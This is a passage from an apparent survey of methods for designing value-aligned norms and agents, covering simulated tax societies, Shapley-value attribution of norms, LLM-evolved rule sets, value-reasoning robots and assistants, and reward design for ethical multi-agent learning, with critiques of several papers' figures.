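| Baseline | 0.34 | -0.59 | -0.22 | -0.59 |
| For equality | 0.95 | -0.28 | -0.26 | -0.28 |
| For fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| For the product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Compromise | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The compromise scores 0.74 on both values, but Montes and Sierra admit that it isn't much of an improvement on the rules for the product. Under the compromise, the Gini index is 0.13 and 87% of the evaders are in the poorest group, compared with 0.145 and 94% under the rules for the product. Many people would accept slightly more inequality to have more of the evaders in the poorest group, but optimizing only the lowest score rules out that trade.

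Summary scores also hide class divisions. Under the compromise, agents split into two classes, one with less than 50 units of wealth and one with more, and all the evaders are in the lower class. The equality score stays reasonably high because each class is fairly equal within itself. A designer who took equality to mean a society without classes would have to change the grounding and search again.

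A program can also give the designer a range of compromises instead of one. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) does this with a model called NOVA, which searches for a Pareto front, a set of solutions in which any that is better than another on one value is worse on a different value. The four rule sets that Montes and Sierra found would all remain if compared with one another this way, since each gives up some equality for fairness or the reverse. The designer does not have to weight the values before seeing the options.

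NOVA also lets different agents hold different values. In its version of the tax society, the government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The richest group wants a large share of total wealth, the next richest wants to gain from redistribution, and the poorest wants to pay little tax. The second-poorest group has no values, so the researchers can see how the others' values affect it. After the program finds the front, the agents vote to choose one solution from it.

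With only equality and fairness as targets, the vote picked rules that scored 0.86 and 0.80. Riad and colleagues present this as better than the earlier results, but the printed solution breaks the model's limits. It catches 92% of evaders, although the cap is 50%, and its redistribution shares add up to 276%. The program may rescale the shares before paying them out, but the higher detection rate still makes fairness much easier to achieve, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

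The voting rule is also odd. Each agent picks one of the norms at random and votes for the solution with the highest number for its own group. This makes sense for shares of the fund, but for taxes, as the paper describes it, agents vote for the highest tax on themselves. With all five values as targets, the winning solution taxes the poorest group at 71%, more than any other group, although a low tax was the one thing that group wanted. This problem doesn't undermine the idea of showing people a range of compromises and letting them choose, but an agent should vote on how well each solution serves its values.

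### Which norm does the work

Suppose the designer wants to simplify the tax code and drop whichever norm matters least. Removing one norm at a time can mislead, because norms depend on one another. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. The program adds the norms one at a time in every possible order and records how much each one changes the alignment score when it arrives. The Shapley value of a norm is the average of those changes:

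φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [Algn(norms before i, plus i) - Algn(norms before i)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n norms.

In a made-up example, a town can use a speed camera, a fine for speeding, or both. With neither, safety scores 0. The camera alone scores 0.1 because some drivers slow down when they see it, and the fine alone scores 0 because nobody detects speeding. Together they score 0.5. The camera adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The fine adds 0 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the whole improvement of 0.5.

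In the tax society, removing a norm means resetting its numbers to the baseline. Each column below shows how much each norm contributed to the score that the column's rules were designed to raise.

| Norm | For equality | For fairness | For the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
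| Sum | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.83 |
| Gain over the baseline | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Montes and Sierra prove that the sum must equal the gain over the baseline. It does for equality and for fairness. For the product, the published values add up to 0.83, but the paper gives the total as 0.88. Rounding four numbers to two decimals can change their sum by at most 0.02, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

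Montes and Sierra conclude from the first column that collecting taxes creates equality. That is doubtful, because the baseline already splits the fund equally. The redistribution norm is therefore credited only for departing from an equal split, which the equality rules hardly do, and the tax, which the baseline lacks, is credited with the equalising effect of the payments. With a flat tax of 27%, equal payments and no evaders, the tax alone leaves inequality unchanged, as the flat tax did in the prisoner's dilemma. The equal payments then raise the poor proportionally more than the rich. The gap between any two agents shrinks to 73% of its size each round and to about 4% after ten, which gives an equality score of about 0.97.

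The zero for the tax in the last column is also misleading. Without a tax, there is no fund to share and, if the fine is a percentage of the tax, nothing to fine. Adding the tax last therefore raises the score from -0.22 to 0.66. For its average to be zero, adding it earlier must sometimes lower the score. This makes sense, since a tax without detection lets evaders collect payments without contributing and become the richest. Montes and Sierra check for such cases. They call a set of rules monotone if adding a norm never lowers the score, and only the rules for equality met this condition. In a set that isn't monotone, a Shapley value of zero doesn't mean that the designer can drop the norm without lowering the score.

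### Judging rules by their kind

Montes and Sierra have to simulate a society before they can tell whether a rule is fair. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from a list of candidate norms and takes it as given which values each one supports. A program then chooses a subset of norms that do not conflict or overlap and whose total cost stays within a budget. The aim is to support the more important values, represent as many of the candidates as possible and keep the cost low.

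The paper's example is border control at an airport. One norm lets all passengers cross without doing anything. Another requires everyone to register a passport, and a third requires everyone to fill in a form. Two narrower norms require the form from only some passengers, one from locals and the other from visitors. Free passage conflicts with the passport norm and the general form norm. The passport and the form can replace each other, so the program would not pick both.

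The program can account only for conflicts between norms that somebody has recorded. For example, the paper lists free passage for everyone and a required form for locals as an acceptable combination, although locals can't cross without doing anything further if they have to fill in a form. Nobody had marked those two norms as incompatible.

Some of the same researchers saw a problem with turning preferences into numbers, because decision-makers usually have only qualitative information, such as which values they prefer. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) derive a ranking of norm systems directly from a ranking of values.

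A later paper from the group, *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, links norms to values using the idea from moral philosophy that a norm's merit depends on the action it regulates. For each value, people score how praiseworthy it is to perform an action (a⁺) and to skip it (a⁻), both from -1 to 1. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value to degree (a⁺ - a⁻)/2. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign, and the designer chooses what fraction of the obligation's score a permission gets.

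In the worked example, agents on a path find litter. Cleaning up litter that blocks the way scores 0.8 for civility and skipping it scores 0, so an obligation to clean up blocking litter promotes civility by 0.4. For timeliness, the scores are -0.5 and 0.5, so the obligation demotes it by 0.5. Civility ranks higher and counts double, which gives the obligation a total score of 2 × 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.3. An obligation to clean up all visible litter scores 0, and permission to kick litter aside scores -1, so the program picks the obligation to clean up blocking litter.

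The doubling comes from a formula that converts rankings into weights, and nobody in the example said that civility matters twice as much. The result holds as long as civility counts between 1.25 and 5 times as much as timeliness. Below that range, the obligation has a negative score, so having no such norm is better. Above it, agents should clean up everything they see.

The same paper tries the method on survey data from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, with religiosity and permissiveness as the values. It recommends permitting adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce in Sweden and the Czech Republic, and prohibiting both in Albania. It takes the weights and judgements from religious and non-religious respondents, as Lera-Leri and colleagues did. Weighting each group's average answer by the group's size gives the average answer of the whole sample, so here the values add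 nothing to an ordinary opinion poll. The method also makes the same recommendation on adoption for the Czech Republic, where the margin is 0.07, as for Sweden, where it is 0.56. The paper offers the study only as an illustration and warns that its approach shares the known weaknesses of utilitarianism. In Albania, for example, a majority's opinion decides what a minority may do.

### Outcomes against kinds

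Judging norms by their kind is easy because it requires no model of how a society works, and anyone can read the reasons for a choice. It also allows for the conviction that some rules are wrong whatever they achieve. For example, someone might reject the fairness rules in the tax society because those rules can take everything a person owns, and an outcome score of 0.93 would not remove that objection.

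But the tax society also shows that labelling a rule with the value it promotes can be a poor way to predict results. Most people would say that catching more tax cheats and fining them harder promotes fairness. The compromise has the harshest combination of the four, with a 45% chance of detection and an 85% fine, but it scores 0.74 for fairness. The rules for the product score 0.88, with a 31% chance of detection and a 77% fine. The difference must come from the tax rates and payments.

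Adding up separate scores for each norm makes the problem worse. *Encoding Ethics* scores a set of norms by summing its members' scores, so each norm counts the same whatever other norms are in the set. In the tax society, however, adding detection can turn a harmful tax into an indispensable one.

A rule's outcomes are therefore a better guide than its kind when norms interact and the designer has a reliable model of the system. Judging rules by kind is useful for limiting the search. A designer who objects to confiscation could forbid any rule that takes more than half of someone's wealth, then let the program look for the best rules within that limit. Montes and Sierra's procedure already allows this, because every adjustable number in the rules has a permitted range.

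Neither method involves asking the people who live under the rules what they think of them. Noriega and colleagues propose to assess rules in three ways: whether they achieve the agreed goals, whether their side effects are worth it, and whether each group of stakeholders accepts them according to its own values. The fairness rules would pass the first test, but the 30 honest agents stuck in the poorest group would probably reject them in the third. The designer could learn this by asking those agents.

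### Agents that follow a script

The agents in the tax society don't make decisions. Evaders always try to evade, honest agents always pay, and nobody works less or leaves when the tax rate reaches 79%. The fund grows by 5% whatever happens. Montes and Sierra kept the example simple on purpose, and they expect the best rules to change with the mix of agents.

The change could be large, because evading under the equality rules costs 71% of the tax on average, so every honest agent who cared only about money would start to evade. The score of 0.95 depends on 190 agents never acting on this incentive. The procedure can handle agents who respond to the rules, since it only needs a simulation that it can score, but its results are only as good as the model of how people respond.

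Enforcement is also free in the simulation, so the search can raise the chance of detection to 50% without any expense. A real tax office would have to hire inspectors. Serramia and colleagues include a budget in their 2018 method, and a designer could add one to the simulation by taking the cost of inspections out of the fund.

The example has only 12 numbers to set. Computing Shapley values for its four norms requires simulating 16 combinations of norms, but 20 norms would require simulating more than a million. Montes and Sierra leave the question of the search's scalability to later work.

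*LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the scripted taxpayers with simulated workers who adapt to the tax policy. A language model acts as the planner and proposes tax rates. Its rates raised the study's measure of social welfare by 93% over the current American tax schedule. A schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, and fine-tuned by trying many small changes, raised it by 114%, but that search started from the language model's own solution, which gave it an advantage. The study is good evidence that a language model can find sensible tax rates without a formula, but it measured welfare only among simulated workers.

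### Searching for rules in words

In all these methods, a person must first write the norms, and the program then fills in numbers or picks from a list. Because language models can read rules written in ordinary sentences, researchers have begun to search over the sentences themselves.

In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026), a language model turns a management goal into a single norm. Following the prompt, the model specifies the event that triggers the norm, the actions it requires or forbids, the evidence that would show a violation, and ways to enforce and appeal it. The model also gets lists of the actions and evidence that exist in the simulated society, to keep it from writing a rule that nobody could check. The appeal is a useful addition because agents in the tax society have no way to contest a fine.

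Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolve whole sets of written rules, which they call constitutions. Six language-model agents in two teams gather materials on a small grid to finish two building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least, so an agent can benefit from attacking a rival. The score is 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival - 0.2 × conflict, with a minimum of 0. Since at most two of the six agents can survive, the highest possible score is 0.6. The same language model that plays the agents also analyzes each simulation and rewrites the rules.

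| Rules | Productivity | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 26% | 100% | 0 |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written in one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Found by evolution | 91% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved rules are concrete, and the most important one requires agents to deposit their materials before doing anything else. Agents that followed the evolved rules used less than 1% of their actions to communicate, compared with 62% under the helpful, harmless and honest rules.

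The result is evidence that specific rules work better than vague ones. It is weaker evidence about values, because the two sets of rules led to the same survival rate and no conflict, and differed only in productivity. The search also slightly overrates the constitutions it selects. It scored each one on only two simulations, and the best score was 0.577, but the final constitution averaged 0.556 over ten runs. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck, so a designer should score the chosen rules again on new simulations.

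A more serious problem appears when circumstances change. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared evolved rules with rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. In one test, a public goods game, each agent gets 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool, which the game multiplies and divides equally. Agents can also spend a token to take three from another agent. The evolved rules told agents to contribute all 10 tokens and punish anyone who gave less. The researchers evolved these rules with a multiplier of 1.5, then lowered the multiplier without changing the rules.

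| Pool multiplier | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With the new multiplier of 0.75, a contribution of 10 tokens returns only 7.5 to the group, so the best rule is to contribute nothing. The evolved rules still forced agents to contribute and went from best to worst. The agents who voted could see the new multiplier and wrote rules to suit it.

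Voting also had a weakness, because in 30 runs no group proposed that agents pay to punish one another, the mechanism that made the evolved rules effective. Niranjani and colleagues think that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members. That may go too far, because one of the voted rules they list is a 5% penalty for low contributions. The groups did lack a sanction that agents could carry out themselves in the game.

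In a third setting, where agents traded goods in pairs, neither kind of rule helped, probably because a good trade depends on what each side privately wants. For settings where rules do help, Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving a first set of rules and letting the agents amend it as conditions change, but they haven't tested this. Agents could then also vote to remove the punishments, so the designer would have to decide which rules they can amend.

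## Agents that reason about values

A speed limit constrains a delivery robot whatever software it runs, but a designer who also builds the robot can make it weigh values each time it chooses what to do. This is most useful for a machine that makes many unrelated decisions for one person, such as a home-care robot that orders meals, books taxis and reminds its user to take medicine. Nobody could write a rule in advance for every choice such a robot will face.

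### The plan that leaves the smallest gaps

*No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, models a much simplified robot of this kind, which gets an elderly person a meal. It is a BDI agent, a common type of program that explicitly represents its beliefs, desires and intentions and has several plans for each goal. Programmers often decide in advance which plan such an agent prefers, for example by the order in which they list the plans. This agent instead chooses between plans based on values.

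Each value v has a target level T(v) and a present level S(v). The present level falls over time if nothing serves the value, and each plan raises or lowers it. The robot looks for the plan that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ sal(v) × (max{T(v) - S(v), 0})²

Here S(v) is the level of v after the plan, and the salience sal(v) is how much v matters for the task. A value at or above its target adds nothing.

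Suppose two values, desire (getting the meal one wants) and health, have equal salience and targets of 100. Desire is at 70 and health is at 90. In the paper's model, pizza raises desire by 20 and lowers health by 5, a frozen meal raises both by 10, and toast raises desire by 5 and lowers health by 10.

| Meal | Desire afterwards | Health afterwards | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 90 | 85 | 10² + 15² = 325 |
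| Frozen meal | 80 | 100 | 20² + 0² = 400 |
| Toast | 75 | 80 | 25² + 20² = 1,025 |

The robot orders pizza. If both levels drop by 5 before the next evening, to 85 and 80, pizza would leave 0² + 25² = 625 and the frozen meal 5² + 10² = 125, so the robot heats the frozen meal. Its choice changes even though the targets and the salience stay the same, so the user can have a treat without eating badly all week.

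Squaring the gaps affects the result because it makes one large gap worse than two moderate ones. If the robot added the gaps without squaring them, the frozen meal would win on the first evening, by 20 to 25. Doubling the salience of health would also make the frozen meal win, since pizza's score would rise to 550 while the frozen meal's stayed at 400.

A standard optimisation program compares whole courses of action, so health affects both whether the robot fetches a pizza and how. Walking to the local pizzeria adds 4 to health but is possible only in good weather. If the chance of good weather is 50%, the program counts this as +2. With four values and four possible meals, the program found an answer in about a quarter of a second.

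The program hides risk because it averages the effects before it squares the gaps. Suppose health is 10 below its target and a new diet is equally likely to raise it by 20 or lower it by 20. The average change is zero, so the diet scores 100, the same as doing nothing. But the diet would leave a gap of 30 in half the cases and no gap in the other half, so the average of the squared gaps is 450. A robot that makes decisions about health should average the squares instead.

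### Needs and minimum standards

People also act on needs, such as hunger or a craving for nicotine. Osman and d'Inverno describe an agent model in which both needs and values drive behaviour, and the values determine which need comes first. For example, two smokers in a café may have equally strong cravings and an equally strong wish to stay with their friends. The one who values pleasure most lights a cigarette, while the one who values other people's health stays with their friends and waits to smoke. *No smoking here* (Dechesne, Di Tosto and colleagues, 2013) uses two agent-based simulations of a smoking ban to model how a society's values relate to its acceptance of a norm and compliance with it.

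Another approach treats a value as a minimum standard. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), an agent accepts a fact about the world only if the fact scores at least as high on every value as the agent requires. For example, an agent with a high standard for taste rejects a bad cup of coffee that an agent who cares little about taste would drink. Suppose an agent requires 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement. An outcome that scores 2 for privacy and 1 for law enforcement fails, although it would pass if the agent compared only the totals.

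Standards protect each value from being traded away, but an agent with several high standards may find no option acceptable. The home-care robot would then have no meal to serve, whereas the method of Cranefield and colleagues always picks an option. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their filter is strict and say they are developing more lenient versions.

### Reasons and rankings

An agent that reasons by argument needs only a ranking of values, not the numbers that both methods above require. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Value-based Argumentation* starts from a standard model of arguments and attacks between them, in which every attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. It then attaches a value to each argument, so that an attack fails if the person judging it, called the audience, ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. For example, Sarah can't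 afford a holiday if she buys a new car. If she ranks the holiday's value above the car's, she can reject this objection to the holiday and keep her old car, but a car lover would give up the holiday.

Factual arguments carry the value "truth", which every audience must rank first to prevent wishful thinking. Sarah's preference for the holiday therefore can't lead her to conclude that it is free.

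Arguments for an action follow a pattern: in the present circumstances, we should perform an action to reach new circumstances, which achieve a goal that promotes a value. The home-care robot might argue that its user has not eaten since breakfast, so it should heat the frozen meal to give her a balanced dinner, which promotes health. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 17 critical questions that can produce attacks on such an argument. Some are factual, such as whether the action would have the stated result. Others concern values, such as whether a side effect harms a different value. If the user wanted pizza, one objection is that the frozen meal goes against her desire. This objection succeeds unless she ranks health above desire.

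The ranking saves the designer from choosing weights, but it doesn't account for how much of each value is gained or lost. For someone who ranks health first, a tiny gain in health defeats even ten objections based on desire, however strongly the person dislikes the meal.

Some arguments survive under every ranking of values. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, where A and B promote safety and C promotes freedom. If freedom ranks higher, B's attack on C fails, so C survives. If safety ranks higher, C's attack on A fails, so A survives and defeats B, which was the only threat to C. Everyone should therefore accept C, although people with different rankings will disagree about A and B. An agent that finds such an argument doesn't need to know anybody's ranking. But finding one can be hard, because ten values have more than 3.6 million rankings and no known method is fast in every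 case. Evaluating the arguments for one known ranking is quick, provided that no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that promote the same value.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon test the approach on a well-known puzzle. A farmer must cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, and the boat holds only one of them at a time. If he leaves them unattended, the dog will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the seeds. The farmer ranks keeping the chicken and seeds first, then progress, then the company of the dog. At each step he chooses the action with the best argument. He takes the chicken across, returns alone, takes the dog, brings the chicken back, takes the seeds, returns alone and fetches the chicken. He never plans ahead, and he takes the dog before the seeds only because he likes its company.

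This is less impressive than it looks, because the designers built part of the solution into the values. Bringing the chicken back seems to undo progress, so they counted it as a smaller setback than returning to an earlier state, explaining that moving an item back might be a step toward a solution. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem would have to plan ahead to know which setbacks to count as smaller.

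### When other agents are present

The farmer's puzzle already contains other agents, since the result of rowing away depends on what the dog does. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon extended their pattern of argument to cases where an action's effect depends partly on another agent's choice. In the ambulance experiment, each car had a good argument for pulling over to its usual side, because this clears the road and promotes safety. One of the critical questions is whether other agents could bring about a different result. A car that considered this question would find that its argument depended on the other driver's convention.

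Values also affect how agents talk to one another. In a persuasion dialogue, what matters is how the listener ranks values. A trader who wants faster robots in the covered market may care most about freedom of movement, but this won't convince a shopper who ranks safety first. The trader needs an argument from safety, perhaps that slow robots block the aisles and make people trip. If there is no such argument, the trader first has to change the shopper's ranking. In deliberation, nobody's ranking has priority, and the participants look for one they can all accept.

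Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, also let the model record where agents differ about what promotes a value.

### Judging a rule through someone else's values

*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that agents, rather than their designer, choose the norms they follow. A person gives each agent its values as goals that it can satisfy to different degrees, with a threshold for how much is enough. An agent that cares strongly about equality would object to a moderately unequal distribution of wealth, whereas one that cares little would tolerate it. Each agent judges a norm by its likely outcomes, as Montes and Sierra's search program did. The agents then vote, argue or negotiate over which norms to adopt.

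The paper proposes this without simulating it, and leaves reasoning about other agents' actions to later work. Osman also describes a mechanism that uses theory of mind, the ability to represent what somebody else believes or wants. This lets an agent judge a norm by other agents' value systems as well as its own. Osman expects that this could eventually help agents negotiate over their norms.

In the market example, an agent could badly underestimate a shopper's opposition if it knew her weights but used its own grounding. Suppose it considers medium speed on behalf of a shopper who gives safety 90% of the weight. With the earlier scores, medium speed gets 0.51 and slow speed 0.74, so the agent expects her to object only mildly. But she may take near misses more seriously than the agent does, so that 5 near misses per 100 crossings already mean a safety score of 0 instead of 0.5. Medium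 speed then gets only 0.06 from her, and slow speed gets 0.56.

Agents therefore face the same problem of learning people's values as the programs that watched drivers choose routes. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that behaviour alone can't reveal everything people care about, but that human values have a rational structure, so a program can infer some of them from others. For example, somebody who values her health and knows that exercise improves it will probably value a park nearby. Inferring values this way would let an agent learn from fewer observations, but people's values are not always so consistent.

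Knowing another agent's values can also help an agent decide whether to trust it. Osman and d'Inverno describe an approach that bases trust on shared values when there is no record of past behaviour. Its weakness is that an agent that wants to be trusted has a reason to misrepresent its values.

Any agreement will also need revision because, as Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues point out, a system's norms don't stay aligned with its members' values.

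### Bargaining for more than one's own gain

Osman also reports work on negotiating agents that consider social values, such as fairness and equality, alongside their own gain. A hypothetical example shows how this could change their behaviour. Two delivery companies negotiate over ten early-morning slots. One company's agent scores an offer by its own share of the slots and by equality, which is 1 minus the difference between the two shares. If it gets x slots out of ten and gives equality the weight w, the score is

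(1 - w) × x/10 + w × (1 - |2x - 10|/10)

Above five slots, each extra slot changes the score by (1 - 3w)/10. The agent's ideal is therefore all ten slots if w is below one third, just as if it were selfish, and an equal split if w is above one third. An equality weight of 0.3 wouldn't change the agent's opening demand, although a designer might expect it to make the agent ask for a fair share.

Now suppose w is 0.5 and the other company is selfish and offers only three slots. The agent scores this offer as 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. If the talks fail, both companies get nothing, which is perfectly equal and scores 0.5. The agent therefore refuses, although both companies would be better off with the deal. An opponent who expects this refusal will offer four slots, which score 0.6. But if the opponent doesn't expect it, the weight on equality prevents an agreement. Scoring equality relative to what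 each side gains over no deal might avoid this problem.

### Assistants that protect other people

An assistant that serves one person often affects others. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed assistants that consider both their users and the other people affected. Their example is a phone app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised to keep his mother Grace informed when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. Frank enjoys sharing and values recognition, while Harold cares mostly about privacy.

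The assistant scores how well each option serves every value of both men, partly by whether the option complies with the norms. For each value, it then calculates an option's loss compared with the best available option, scales that loss from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the value's weight. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, while Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each and his security has 1. The options don't differ on the other values.

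| Share with | Frank's total loss | Harold's total loss | Sum | Largest loss on one value | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the average of the sum and the largest loss, after each is rescaled from 0 for the best option to 1 for the worst. The assistant picks the option with the lowest score, which is to share only with Grace. This keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's wishes. The assistant would have told everyone if it had used only the sum, or given the sum more than three quarters of the weight.

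Ajmeri and colleagues connect this method with Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but the largest loss in the table is for a single value, not a person's total. If the assistant shares only with Grace, Frank loses 5 in total, which is more than Harold loses under any option. Frank's loss looks small because it is spread over three values. The method therefore favours people with one strong concern over people with several moderate ones. Most people would probably agree with the decision about Harold, but they might defend it by his right to privacy rather than the size of his loss.

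To test the approach, the researchers asked 58 university students who they would share their location with in eight situations, such as a graduation ceremony, a night hike or a bar they had entered with a fake ID. They then simulated 580 assistants, each with one student's preferences, moving between these places for 2,000 steps. They compared their method with three simpler ones: following the user's own preferences, choosing the most restrictive option that anyone present prefers, and choosing the most popular option. The worst experience in an interaction is the lowest score that anyone involved gets.

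| Method | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | -0.568 | 0.279 |
| Most popular option | 1.276 | -1.154 | 0.241 |
| User's own preferences | 1.226 | -1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive option | 1.065 | -1.554 | 0.218 |

Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best and worst experiences over a period. Elessar scored best on all three measures, though its average was only 2% higher than the most popular option's. The people who fared worst benefited more, losing about half as much as under the other methods. The most restrictive option did badly because it doesn't work for anyone who wants to share.

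In three more simulations, most agents were cautious about privacy in one, selective in another and relaxed in the third. Elessar again produced the best experience for the worst-off agent and the greatest fairness in each. In the relaxed society, however, the most popular option produced a slightly higher average experience (1.387 against 1.383).

This is good evidence that the calculation protects people when an assistant knows their preferences. It doesn't show that an assistant could find out those preferences, because the researchers set the numbers for each student's values in advance. Nobody used the app, and 81% of the students were men. Ajmeri and colleagues also warn that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest that a society would need sanctions as well as ethical agents.

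### The cost of writing it all down

The main objection to these methods is that people must specify so much by hand. Even the simplified meal robot needs 18 numbers for the effects of its plans, all on comparable scales, plus the targets, the salience and the rate at which each level falls. Heidari, Jensen and Dignum note in *Simulations with Values* that no widely applicable method existed for translating abstract values into concrete choices. Osman and d'Inverno criticise much of the field for using values as mere labels. A robot given only "health +10" can't determine whether the frozen meal is still healthy for a user who has just developed high blood pressure.

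Agents can learn some of this knowledge, but learning has the faults described earlier. An agent that reasons with a language model needs fewer hand-written numbers, though it is harder to tell what produced its choices.

Designers also need access to the agent's software, so these methods suit the maker of a home-care robot or a phone assistant better than the operator of a market or a platform.

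Ajmeri and colleagues add that, because Cranefield and colleagues leave out norms, their agent would need a complete understanding of values to act well. A norm can make up for knowledge that an agent lacks. Frank's assistant, for instance, can follow Harold's prohibition without knowing why privacy matters to him.

### Explaining a choice

Defenders of explicit reasoning reply that it lets an agent explain its decisions. Cranefield and colleagues argue that a few values can explain decisions across very different situations, so a user can learn to predict what a robot will do.

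Explicit reasoning also lets outsiders find mistakes by redoing the arithmetic, including one in the same paper. In its main example, all targets are 100, and the levels of desire, health, wealth and sustainability are 110, 50, 80 and 20. Cranefield and colleagues report that when these values are equally salient, the best choice is pizza from the local company. By their printed formula, however, the pizza scores about 9,521 and the frozen meal 6,554, so the robot should choose the frozen meal, which has the lower and therefore better score. The formula, the numbers or the program must contain an error.

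Most users will not check formulas, so an agent has to explain itself in words. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, describes a program that does this for BDI agents. Suppose Jo can get poor coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from a colleague called Ann, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. When someone asks why Jo went to the shop, the program finds the point in the plan where Jo chose. It reports the condition that made the choice possible (Jo had money), the conditions that ruled out other options (Ann was out) and the preference that decided between the rest (shop coffee is better than kitchen coffee). It can also report that Jo tried another option and failed. These reasons come from the same plans and preferences that Jo used to choose.

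Two studies asked people which explanations they preferred. In one, 109 online workers ranked five explanations of how the agent got its coffee. They preferred explanations that compared the options by quality or cost over those that gave only facts or goals. The exception was a vague claim that the coffee was the best possible, which two of the three groups ranked last. In the other study, which used a software assistant, people liked explanations that combined preferences, beliefs and goals, and including preferences was most strongly associated with a high ranking. They didn't like explanations of how one step prepared for the next.

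The studies support the claim that people want an agent's explanations to mention values, as long as the agent also says how the options compare. But the studies measured which explanations people liked, and a pleasant explanation can make a bad decision seem reasonable. A stricter test would give some agents the wrong values, such as putting cost above health for a frail user, and count how many people notice the error from the explanations.

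## Designing rewards so that agents learn ethical behaviour

Explicit reasoning about values suits agents whose plans are written by a designer. Many robots learn from rewards instead, and their software may contain no plan or ranking that a designer could edit. To make such a robot considerate, the designer has to change what it is rewarded for.

When several agents learn at once, researchers model the setting as a Markov game, which has the usual states, actions and transitions, plus a separate reward for each agent. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 counts as 0.8 one step later and 0.64 two steps later.

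The best policy for one agent usually depends on what the others do. A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Everyone keeping right on a road is an equilibrium, but keeping right would be dangerous where everyone else keeps left. A dominant policy is best for an agent whatever the others do. Wearing a seat belt comes close, since it protects a driver however other people drive.

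### Agents that somebody else built

Suppose the operator of the covered market lets delivery companies train their robots in a simulator of the building. The operator can't choose how the robots learn, but it sets the rewards in the simulator, and the robots will learn whatever behaviour brings the most reward. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) call this the environment designer's approach in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*. The designer tries to make ethical behaviour the most rewarding option, so that agents learn it no matter who built them.

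The approach has no effect on a company that replaces the simulator's rewards with its own. In the real market, the operator would have to charge fees and pay credits, which influence a robot only if its owner trains it to earn money.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give each agent an individual reward R₀ for its own task and an ethical reward Rₑ. The ethical reward has a normative part, which subtracts points for blameworthy acts, and an evaluative part, which adds points for praiseworthy ones. A robot might lose a point for driving into a queue and gain one for stopping to let a wheelchair user pass. The same act must earn the same ethical reward for every agent, and no act may earn both praise and blame.

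A policy counts as ethical if no other policy would incur smaller penalties and none would earn more praise. It has to be best on both parts separately, so an agent can't make up for driving into queues by stopping for many wheelchairs. Several policies may be ethical in this sense, and the best of them is the one with the highest individual return. The designer then multiplies the ethical reward by a number w, the ethical weight, and pays each agent a single reward:

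R = R₀ + w × Rₑ

### How large the weight must be

Suppose a robot meets a pedestrian in a narrow aisle. Giving way brings it an individual return of 10 and an ethical return of 4, while pushing ahead brings 15 and 1. The robot multiplies the ethical return by a weight w, adds the individual return, and chooses the action with the higher total. Pushing ahead has the higher total when w is 1 (16 to 14), and giving way does when w is 2 (18 to 17). The robot gives way whenever 10 + 4w is greater than 15 + w, so w must exceed 5/3.

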